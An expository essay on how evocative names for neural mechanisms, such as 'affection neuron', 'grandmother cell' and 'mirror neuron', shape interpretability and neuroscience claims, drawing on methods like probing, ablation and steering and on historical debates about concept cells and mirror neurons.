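# How evocative names for neural mechanisms steer interpretability research and claims

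## What is named inside a neural network, and what a name can claim

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside neural networks to learn how the networks produce their outputs. Its researchers give names such as "induction head", "truth direction" and "deception feature" to the patterns of arithmetic they find, much as neuroscientists earlier named "mirror neurons" and a "fear circuit". Many of these names are evocative, meaning that they suggest a function or a mental capacity beyond the observation that prompted them. An evocative name can point researchers to a good experiment, but it can also lead them, and later the public, to treat an untested claim as established.

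### The parts of a network

A neural network is a very large calculation. Its smallest working part is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights. A layer is a group of neurons that all work on the output of the previous layer. The activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Layer $l$ applies a function $f^{(l)}$ to the previous layer's activations, so $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $a^{(0)}$ is the input.

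Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer takes this list as input, computes something and adds the result back. Neurons work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. In "Anna lost her keys", an attention head might bring information about "Anna" to the position of "her".

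A list of 4,000 activations, $a$, defines a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which researchers think some property varies. If $d$ is a vector of length one along that line, the dot product $a \cdot d$ gives the point's position along it as a single number.

A feature is a unit of representation inside a network, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one property or concept. Early work on image models suggested that single neurons might each stand for one thing, such as red or vertical edges. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers still dispute how common such neurons are. One hypothesis is that networks hold features "in superposition", using directions almost at right angles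 to each other to represent more features than they have neurons. To separate these features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers take to carry out one identifiable computation.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Williams and colleagues complain that it sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which does the encoding, from its *content*, which is what it encodes. Williams and colleagues require both in their first-pass definition of a feature, and the model must also use the match between them in some task. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature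 much more loosely, as a subspace of the space of representations, and treats whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. A direction picked at random is therefore a feature under the second definition but probably not under the first. Many people also call every unit that a sparse autoencoder learns a "feature", whatever it does, so a report that a team found ten thousand features could mean any of these things.

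### What the evidence licenses

The easiest way to name a unit is to run a lot of text through the network and read the passages on which the unit is most active. If they are all about baseball, "baseball" is a candidate name. Often another language model now writes the label, and researchers score it by how well it predicts the unit's activity on new text. A high score means that the label separates passages that activate the unit from passages that don't. It doesn't show what the unit does for the model, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high even on random structure. The top passages are also an extreme sample. A unit that peaks on baseball may be moderately active on many other things.

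A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents refusal. They collect prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, store the activations $h$ for each, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, then $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $y$ is refusal, so the activations carry information about whether the model will refuse. Joshi and colleagues, who use this as their running example, conclude only that refusal is decodable from this layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might detect that the prompt mentions weapons, and this could affect both the activations and the refusal.

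To get further, researchers have to change something, and they have three common ways to do it:

- In **ablation** they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see what the network can no longer do.
- In **activation patching** they copy activations from one run into another. They might store the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then run "The Colosseum is in the city of" with one stored activation pasted in. If the answer moves from Rome to Paris, that spot carried information about the landmark which later layers used.
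- In **steering** they add or subtract a direction during a run to change the output.

All of these compare the model's ordinary behaviour with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, its behaviour when a researcher sets the activations to $\tilde{h}$. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. An intervention that induces refusal supports the claim that changing these activations in this way changes refusal on the prompts tested. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals).

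Each method also has a weakness. Ablation can break a behaviour by doing general damage, and it can miss a component if another takes over its work. Patching results depend on the pair of prompts. Steering can push activations to values they never take in ordinary use, so a success shows that a direction *can* drive the output, but not that it normally does. Results can also conflict across methods or prompts. Joshi and colleagues point to probes that accurately read a property from a direction even though steering along that direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. They also point to circuits that pass an ablation test on one set of prompts but are brittle on another.

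A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. A correct answer covers only that run of the model. Joshi and colleagues argue that the field regularly reports evidence from a low rung in the language of a higher one. For example, a sparse autoencoder yields a set of directions that reconstructs its training data well, and people then call these *the* concepts the model has, as if no other set would have done equally well.

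### One unit, three names

Names differ in how much of this evidence they need. Some only describe an observed pattern. A "vertical-edge neuron" is active when an image contains a vertical edge, and to defend the name a researcher needs records of its activations, including records showing that it stays inactive on other images. Other names assign a function. The name "refusal direction" suggests that the model uses that direction to refuse, and a researcher needs interventions to support this claim. Names borrowed from psychology or neuroscience, such as "global workspace" and "deception feature", keep much of their original meaning. To justify "deception feature", a researcher would need an account of what deception is and some reason to think that a language model has the states of mind that deceiving requires. Williams and colleagues list both as open problems.

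In an invented example, a researcher runs a million passages through a small language model and looks at one neuron, number 17 in its layer. Of the hundred passages that activate it most, ninety-four contain a word such as "mother", "brother" or "grandson". Most of the hundred come from novels, letters and greetings cards. The researcher could call the neuron "U17", the "family-word neuron" or the "affection neuron", and the hundred passages fit all three. "U17" implies only that the same passages will activate the neuron again. The other two names differ in what they imply about the results of further experiments.

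| Experiment | If it is a "family-word neuron" | If it is an "affection neuron" |
|---|---|---|
| Show a probate record: "The deceased left two brothers and an aunt" | Active | Silent |
| Show "I love you more than I can say" | Silent | Active |
| Show a letter in which a mother coldly disowns her son | Active | Silent |
| Ablate the neuron while the model continues a love letter | Tone unchanged | Colder prose |
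| Raise its activation while the model writes a weather report | More relatives, if the neuron affects output at all | Warmer prose |

"Family-word neuron" stays close to the data, but even this name goes beyond them. It covers "cousin", which may not occur in the hundred passages, and it leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to "sister company". "Affection neuron" is a much stronger claim. Even if it passed every test in the table, the result would only concern affection as a topic or tone of text. The word can also suggest that the model feels affection for somebody, which none of these experiments test.

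### Surplus meaning

Unlike "U17", "affection neuron" has what psychologists call surplus meaning, which is whatever a scientific term implies beyond the observations that define it. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl used the idea in 1948 to separate two kinds of theoretical term, and *On the “Strength” of Behavior* (Simon, Bernardy and Cowie, 2020) restates the distinction with two examples. Electrical resistance is an "intervening variable", because giving the resistance of a wire means only saying how much current a given voltage will produce. Neptune, before anyone had seen it, was a "hypothetical construct". Adams and Le Verrier proposed the planet to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, but their claim went well beyond that orbit, and someone could have pointed a telescope at the predicted position and found no planet.

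Simon and colleagues accept both sorts of term but worry about researchers who slide between them. They discuss the "strength" of a behaviour, which psychologists sometimes use as shorthand for how often an animal does something and sometimes as the hidden cause of its doing it. The second use easily becomes circular, and the same could happen to U17. A researcher might say that the neuron is active on "my dear mother" because it is the affection neuron, and that we know it is the affection neuron because it is active on phrases like "my dear mother". People stop looking for an explanation because the name sounds like one.

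One response is to allow only operational definitions, which define a term by how it is measured. For example, an experimenter could define hunger as the number of hours since an animal was last fed. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, thought this restriction unrealistic, because a theorist who writes "hunger" almost certainly means more than that. If the theorist means a need of the animal's tissues, hours since feeding will be a misleading measure, because it doesn't account for how much energy the animal has spent.

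Cronbach and Meehl preferred to let the researcher keep the richer term and defend it. In their made-up example, a test called X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Saying that X measures "anxiety proneness" needs a defence that the correlation alone does not, because X might measure academic ambition instead. If it did, a threat to the students' finances should give a different result. The researcher then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims. The last finding matters as much as the others because it counts against the ambition explanation. With this evidence, Cronbach and Meehl would have "substantial confidence" in the name. The table for U17 follows the same procedure.

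### A meaningless symbol or a metaphor

Until researchers have tested what a name implies, they can use a meaningless one instead. The computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended this in 1976, when AI programmers liked to give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he called these names "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", merely begging the question, and is the person most likely to be misled. His advice, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

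The essay *Truly Part Of You* quotes a second version of the test. Programs of the period stored knowledge as links between labelled nodes, such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). The HAPPINESS node contained only "a naked LISP token with a suggestive English name" (LISP is a programming language). Renaming one node gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less like knowledge about happiness. If every name were replaced this way, nobody could tell from the symbols what the program is supposed to be about.

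The test works a little differently on a trained network. McDermott's programmers chose their names before they had any evidence, so little remained once a name was removed. Nobody designed U17, and a researcher who crosses out "affection neuron" still has the hundred passages and the results of any ablation or steering. The substitution also separates claims that rely on the name from those that don't. "Ablating U17 made the letters colder" doesn't rely on it, while "The model writes warmly because of its affection neuron" does and becomes "the model writes warmly because of U17", which a person could at least check.

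The philosopher Richard Boyd came close to the opposite view. *Metaphor and theory change* (Boyd, 2012), an essay that dates from 1979, defends what he called theory-constitutive metaphors. These are metaphors for which scientists have no literal statement yet, whereas most metaphors in science are teaching aids that scientists can replace with a literal statement. Boyd's main examples came from psychologists who described thought as information processing and memory as a store. They didn't know enough about thought and memory to begin with exact definitions, but the metaphors gave them a rough way to talk about them and suggested where to look next. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar progression for temperature, though it didn't involve a metaphor. People started from the feeling that some things are hotter than others, found that a column of mercury tracked this more reliably than the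 hand, and eventually had a theory of molecular motion in which the feeling hardly mattered. Demetaphorization is the process by which a community turns a metaphor into a term with fixed, testable criteria.

*Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 2010) builds on Boyd's view to explain how a scientific term can fail to refer to anything. If a term referred to whatever caused the first observations, it could hardly ever fail, since something always caused them. Cummiskey proposes that the metaphor also supplies some descriptive content, which limits what the term can refer to. So "affection neuron" can turn out to name nothing. The label "U17" avoids that risk, but this is a small advantage because the label gives researchers no reason to compare love letters with probate records.

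Boyd assumed that the world has its own divisions, which a good metaphor helps scientists find. Kuhn (2012), in *Metaphor in science*, a reply from the same 1979 volume, started from the same philosophers of language but doubted that the divisions exist before the language does. In interpretability, Williams and colleagues raise a similar objection to talk of "carving neural networks at their joints". They think different ways of dividing a network can be useful for different goals, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. If they are right, a borrowed word may fit one division and not another. Joshi and colleagues add that networks may contain structure for which people have no word, and that new words might then serve better than existing ones.

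McDermott and Boyd disagree less than they first appear to. McDermott's "until proven innocent" allows researchers to justify a name later, and Boyd's defence depends on researchers going on to investigate what the metaphor suggests. They differ over the default before the results are in. A suggestive name does little harm in a field that promptly tests what it suggests, but otherwise McDermott's symbols look much better. McDermott did not think AI was especially guilty, and he ends his paper by professing "faith that people in other fields would, on inspection", show faults just as bad.

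Such an inspection, in neuroscience or in AI, can put three questions to any name:

1. **Which observation fixed the name?** For U17 it was a hundred passages, most of them with a word for a relative.
2. **What else does the name imply?** "Affection neuron" implies activity on love letters without relatives, an effect on the tone of the output and, for many readers, a feeling.
3. **Which of those implications did anyone test, and how did the tests come out?** For U17 the answer so far is none.

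## Grandmother cells: a joke that became a research question

"Grandmother cell" is an odd scientific term because no observation prompted it. It means a hypothetical neuron that is active only when you see or think of one particular person, such as your grandmother. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin made up the name for a story he told in a lecture at MIT in 1969. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) retells it. In the story, a Russian neurosurgeon called Akakhi Akakhevich treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, who has a troubled relationship with his mother, by cutting out the several thousand brain cells that encode her. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own. Encouraged, Akakhevich goes on to study grandmother cells.

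Lettvin used the name "grandmother cell" to mock the idea that the brain stores a complex concept in particular cells. Within a few years, neuroscientists were using the name seriously.

### Lettvin, Konorski and Barlow

Two years before the lecture, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a line at one particular angle, and they suggested that such cells combine the signals of simpler ones. Konorski supposed that later stages keep combining signals until single cells respond to a whole face, hand or small object. He called these cells "gnostic units", from the Greek for knowledge. Charles Gross and colleagues soon found cells in monkeys that respond to faces, but most turned out to respond to several different faces.

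In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which a small number of active cells high in the visual system account for what a person perceives. William James had speculated in 1890 about a single "pontifical" cell at the top of the brain. Barlow preferred a college of cardinals, with a few very informative cells active at a time. Konorski's theory was about how the brain builds up a response, while Barlow's main claim was about how many cells are active at once, but people came to use "grandmother cell" for either idea.

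The name was useful in some ways. Barwich thinks it drew together three findings of the period: cells respond selectively, specialised cells cluster in particular regions, and signals converge from one stage of processing to the next. A psychologist Barwich quotes liked the name because nobody is born with wiring for their own grandmother, so any such cells would have to be learned. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such a cell existed, but admitted that they had "no good alternative to offer".

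The term "grandmother cell" didn't define what would count as finding one. It was unclear whether the cell had to respond to your grandmother's voice or the smell of her house, or whether it had to still respond after you hadn't seen her for thirty years. Barwich also asks whether the cell is for *my* grandmother or for *any* grandmother. In Lettvin's story it is for a particular person, since the patient lost the idea of his own mother but kept the general idea of a mother. But few people knew the story before the mid-1990s, and many wrote as if the two were the same. People were also confused about the number of cells. Critics liked to ask what happens if the one cell for your grandmother dies, although Lettvin's surgeon had removed thousands and Konorski had also expected many cells for each thing. Barlow later called the term "flippant, incomplete, and not quite accurate" but kept using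 it because people understood it.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best evidence came from people with epilepsy. When drugs don't control the seizures, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for a week or two to find where the seizures start. The usual type has eight microwires at its tip that can record individual neurons (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*). Meanwhile, the patient is awake and can look at pictures.

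Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded in this way from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. They showed patients around ninety pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and other things, and later showed them several different pictures of whatever had produced a response. To count as a response, a cell's activity between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared had to exceed its usual level by five standard deviations.

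One cell responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry, even masked as Catwoman, and to her written name. A face, a mask and a string of letters have no common shape that this second cell could be responding to.

The next day the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. It had not responded to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. Kubska and Kamiński suggest that the cell probably represented the series rather than the actress. They report similar cases. One cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Another, in the same patient as the Aniston cell, responded to both the Sydney Opera House and a Bahá'í temple in India, and the patient later confirmed that he didn't distinguish between the two buildings.

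The temple is a good reason to think the cell tracked what the patient took the picture to show. But reinterpreting a cell's concept to fit its responses is risky as a general defence of grandmother cells. If a researcher may widen the concept from "Aniston" to "*Friends*" whenever the cell responds to something new, no recording could ever show a cell with two concepts. It is just as hard to prove that a cell has only one concept, because a cell that doesn't respond to 80 pictures might respond to the 81st.

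### How many cells, and how many concepts

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) gets around this by estimating how selective the cells are on average. It defines sparseness $a$ as the fraction of the $U$ things a person can recognise that activate a given cell. An ideal grandmother cell has $a = 1/U$, while in a fully distributed code every cell responds to half of the things and $a = 1/2$.

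Suppose that a cell responds to $s$ out of $S$ pictures, and that every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

For a cell that responds to one of 100 pictures, the curve for $a$ peaks at 1%. An ideal grandmother cell would give the same curve if its one object were among the pictures, so one cell's responses reveal very little about whether it is a grandmother cell. Waydo and colleagues therefore extended the method to all the cells in a session, including those that responded to nothing, and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The average estimate of $a$ was 0.54% with the five-standard-deviation threshold and 1.2% with a looser threshold of three.

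The human medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so if 0.54% of them respond to a typical picture, that is roughly five million cells. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so at the same rate each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. The table compares this estimate with other codes, assuming a billion cells and 20,000 objects. The last column gives the number of responses expected in an average session of 42 cells and 88 pictures, counting one cell responding to one picture as one response.

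| Code | Cells per object | Objects per cell | Expected responses per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell for each object | 1 | At most 1 | 0.000004 |
| Every cell has one object | 50,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sparse code, $a$ = 0.54% | 5 million | About 100 | 20 |
| Fully distributed, $a$ = 50% | 500 million | 10,000 | 1,848 |

If each object had only one cell, Quian Quiroga and colleagues could have recorded for the rest of their lives without finding the one for Jennifer Aniston. Even if every cell in the brain responded to exactly one object, they should have seen only about one response in every five sessions. Instead, an average of 16.4 pictures per session produced a response in at least one cell.

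The estimate is rough. The researchers chose celebrities, landmarks and family members because patients knew them, and familiar things probably activate more cells. Most neurons near an electrode are also silent throughout a session, so the recorded cells may be less selective than the rest. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound. Later estimates are lower, at about a million cells per concept or fewer, but none is close to one cell per concept. The model also assumes that all cells are equally selective, which seems wrong. It predicts that 15.9 cells per session will respond to at least one picture, but the observed average was 7.9, so the responsive cells each responded to more pictures than the model predicts.

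### Concept cells

Quian Quiroga and others now call these neurons "concept cells". Like a grandmother cell, a concept cell is highly selective and responds to a person whether they appear as a photograph, a sketch or a name, but it can respond to more than one thing.

It also coincided with better experiments. In one that Kubska and Kamiński describe, researchers blended the faces of Whoopi Goldberg and Bob Marley into an ambiguous picture. A cell that usually responded more to Goldberg than to Marley responded strongly when the patient recognised her in the picture, but not when the patient recognised Marley. In another, Matias Ison and colleagues took cells that responded to one thing but not another and showed the patient composite pictures of both. A cell that responded to Aniston, for example, might be tested with a picture of her in front of the Eiffel Tower. After a few showings,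 the cell responded to the tower too.

The name "concept cell" also has surplus meaning, because it suggests that the cell stores the concept. People with damage to the medial temporal lobe have trouble forming new memories but can still recall old ones, so their concepts must be stored somewhere else. Kubska and Kamiński think the cells may matter mainly for taking in new information and linking it to what a person already knows. Individual cells also don't carry all the information that can be read from the region. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 images from ten categories. A classifier trained on the joint activity of many cells could identify the category of images it had not been trained on.

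### Did the name hide anything?

Barwich argues that "grandmother cell" never went through demetaphorization, and that the lack of fixed criteria caused problems. In the hierarchical account, cells that detect edges feed cells for shapes, which feed cells for objects, until a cell for one person sits at the end of the chain. In the account Barwich prefers, a small group of cells is active for each thing, one cell can belong to several groups, and experience forms the links between cells. Both accounts predict a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston and very little else. Someone who came to the 2005 recordings with "grandmother cell" in mind could easily take them as support for the hierarchy without considering the alternative.

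The Eiffel Tower experiment helps separate the two accounts, since no chain of edges and shapes leads from an actress to a tower. Another of Barwich's examples is weaker. A cell that responded to Bill Clinton didn't respond to other American presidents. This counts against a cell for the category "president", but not against a cell for one particular person, which is what Lettvin's surgeon would have expected.

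In a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, information systems researcher Asim Roy (2020) rejects the contrast between concept cells and grandmother cells. Roy points out that earlier writers had already described grandmother cells as responding across the senses, which requires learned associations. Concept cells are selective, abstract and indifferent to the form of the stimulus, and Roy holds that grandmother cells are too. If the two are the same, any argument against one is an argument against the other. Roy adds that a cell whose activity has a meaning can't be part of a population code, because the activity of one cell in such a code by definition has no meaning by itself.

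That last argument fails on the numbers. If a cell responds to 0.54% of 20,000 objects, its activity narrows the possibilities to about 108, which is a lot of information but not enough to identify one object. If a second, unrelated cell is also active, on average less than one wrong object still fits. Meaning comes in degrees, and a cell's activity can have some meaning without being enough to identify an object on its own.

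Roy has a better case on the definition. Barwich ties grandmother cells to the hierarchical theory, but no agreed definition does so. Roy's preferred definition, however, goes well beyond cells for a particular person to include cells for whole categories such as cars and houses, and Barwich accuses Roy of trying to "redefine a notion into existence". Each of them could still choose a definition fifty years after the lecture, which is pretty good evidence for Barwich's main claim.

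The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers had offered a more careful defence in 2009, arguing for "localist" coding, in which each unit stands for one thing although similar things may partly activate it. In a localist model of reading, the unit for "dog" may be slightly active when the word is "fog". On this view, a response to Lisa Kudrow doesn't refute an Aniston cell, because what matters is how the rest of the brain uses the signal. Barwich replies that Bowers shows only that such cells are possible. Recordings from a few dozen cells in a hospital ward can't show what a billion others do with the output, but in an artificial network researchers can examine how other units use it.

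### Monosemantic and polysemantic

In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues took up the comparison with the Halle Berry cell in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, they found a neuron that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. The comparison led to a good experiment. If written words and objects activate the same neurons, a word should be able to override an object. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. But "multimodal" meant less here than in the brain, because some cells in patients responded to a name spoken aloud, whereas these CLIP neurons received only pixels, some of which spelled words.

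Most neurons looked much less selective. Interpretability researchers call a neuron "monosemantic" if it responds to one thing and "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things, by analogy with words such as "bank" that have several meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the standard example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The paper concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A later section covers the features these produce and how they are labeled.

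"Polysemantic" sounds descriptive, but people often use it as if it also implied an explanation, superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features, baseball as the direction $(1, 1)$ and grief as the direction $(1, -1)$. The first neuron is active for both features, so it is polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles and the network has as many neurons as features, so nothing is in superposition.

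### The case for single neurons in 2026

Early measurements made most neurons look uninterpretable. Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues later showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a language model's neurons give as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

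Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread its evidence. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

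A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately. A neuron whose positive values went with baseball and whose negative values went with grief would count as two clean poles. The figure also depends on how far one looks into the weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the figure as a rough guide. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

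Whether a neuron seems polysemantic depends a lot on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but watching it through training would show one function that had expanded. This is a real explanation when the training record supports it. Without that record, a connection between two topics is as easy to find as the one between Aniston and *Friends*.

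Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tries to rely less on that judgement. It traces which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and groups the neuron's activity by function. This is the evidence needed under Bowers's argument, and nobody has it for the Aniston cell. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one function or one that was overwhelmingly important, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". Written descriptions of the neurons were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text, which is a fairly easy comparison.

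In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. Each neuron in a language model adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ is a vector fixed by training. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

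This measure differs from Cammarata's, and the architecture makes the result more likely. Because $w_i$ never changes, a neuron can only push the output along one line, however varied the texts that activate it. The finding is that this line rarely mixes unrelated concepts in a given case. A neuron can still look like nonsense when a researcher reads the passages that activate it most, which is how most of the older studies judged neurons.

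Even a neuron that does only one job can share that job with many others. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's expert layers raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

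These counts don't contradict the 90% figure, because a quarter of a million neurons could each have one job. inneratom-ai plan to test that figure next with a labelling study, which will need a rule for deciding when two jobs are related.

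## Mirror neurons: from a motor response to a theory of empathy

The name "mirror neuron" started from an observation, unlike "grandmother cell". In the summer of 1991, Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti, neuroscientists at the University of Parma, were studying how the brain represents movement. They were recording single cells in macaque monkeys, in area F5 of the premotor cortex, where many cells are active when the monkey grasps, holds or tears something. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), Gallese picked up some objects to show them to a monkey before the experiment began, and cells that had been active when the monkey itself grasped objects became active again.

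The first report, *Understanding motor events* (di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues, 1992), didn't use the word "mirror"; the name came four years later. But it already had "understanding" in its title, and it concluded that premotor cells can retrieve a movement from "the meaning of the observed actions".

### What the monkeys did and saw

Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996), in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, recorded 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey took raisins, pieces of apple and solid shapes of various sizes, which required different grips, and watched an experimenter grasp, place and handle such objects. Ninety-two of the neurons, or 17%, were active both when the monkey acted and when it watched, and the researchers called these "mirror neurons". Another 25 were active only when it watched.

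The cells responded to only a narrow range of sights. A hand taking a raisin activated them, but the raisin alone or a hand miming the same grip did not. Faces, waving and threatening gestures had no effect. When the experimenter used pliers, the response was weak or absent.

Gallese and colleagues checked some ordinary explanations. A monkey sees its own hand when it grasps food, so the cells might have been purely visual. But all 14 cells tested in the dark were still active when the monkey grasped. The monkey might also have been tensing its muscles as it watched, but recordings from its hand and mouth muscles showed no sign of this. None of 49 cells in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, responded when the monkey watched. That result didn't hold up in general. The review *Corticospinal mirror neurons* notes that researchers later found mirror-like activity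 there too.

They then compared the action each cell responded to when the monkey did it with the action it responded to when the monkey watched.

| Match between doing and seeing | Cells | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 29 (31.5%) | Active when the monkey digs food out of a hole with its index finger, and when the experimenter does |
| Broad | 56 (60.9%) | Active when the monkey uses a precision grip, and when the experimenter uses either that or a whole-hand grip |
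| No clear match | 7 (7.6%) | |

The word "mirror" fits the 29 strict cells best. Most of the broad group, 46 cells, responded to one of the monkey's own actions but to two or more of the experimenter's, such as grasping and manipulating. A response from one of these cells therefore didn't show which of those actions the experimenter was doing. The seven cells with no clear match still counted as mirror neurons because the definition only required a cell to respond both when the monkey did something and when it saw something done.

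Gallese and colleagues explained that their labels "grasping neurons" and "placing neurons" were "neutral as far as their function is concerned", but they did not add this caveat to "mirror".

The researchers considered two functions for the cells. The first was to prepare the monkey to copy what it saw. They rejected this because the monkeys didn't copy, and because the cells stopped firing as the food moved towards the monkey, when it should have been preparing to grasp. They preferred the idea that the cells produce an internal representation of the movement, which might help with learning and "understanding". By "understanding" they meant recognising that someone is performing an action, telling it apart from similar actions and using the information to act appropriately. They added that this need not involve self-consciousness.

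This definition is modest, but the experiment didn't test it. It measured the cells' activity, with no separate measure of what the monkeys recognised. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* later made this its main criticism of the whole literature. If researchers treat a mirror response as the sign that a monkey has understood, no experiment can show a mirror response occurring without understanding.

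### From grasping to reading minds

The 1996 paper also began extending the idea to humans. Area F5 probably corresponds to the human Broca's area, which is important for speech. Gallese and colleagues therefore speculated that humans have similar cells for mouth and tongue movements, and that we perceive speech by matching it to those movements. They had some human evidence for a matching system. When people watched someone grasp an object, a magnetic pulse to their motor cortex produced larger twitches in the hand muscles they would have used for the same grasp. Brain scans also showed activity near Broca's area. But neither method records single cells.

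In 1998 Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman extended the idea to mental states (Shepherd, 2022, *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*). They proposed that when you watch an action, your brain simulates it, which brings up the intention you would have had, and you attribute that intention to the other person. In 2000 the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran compared mirror neurons to DNA and predicted that they would "provide a unifying framework" for mental abilities that had resisted experiment (quoted in Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*). In January 2006 the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Cells That Read Minds". By then others had connected the cells with empathy, imitation and autism, and some later used them to explain drug addiction and political strife.

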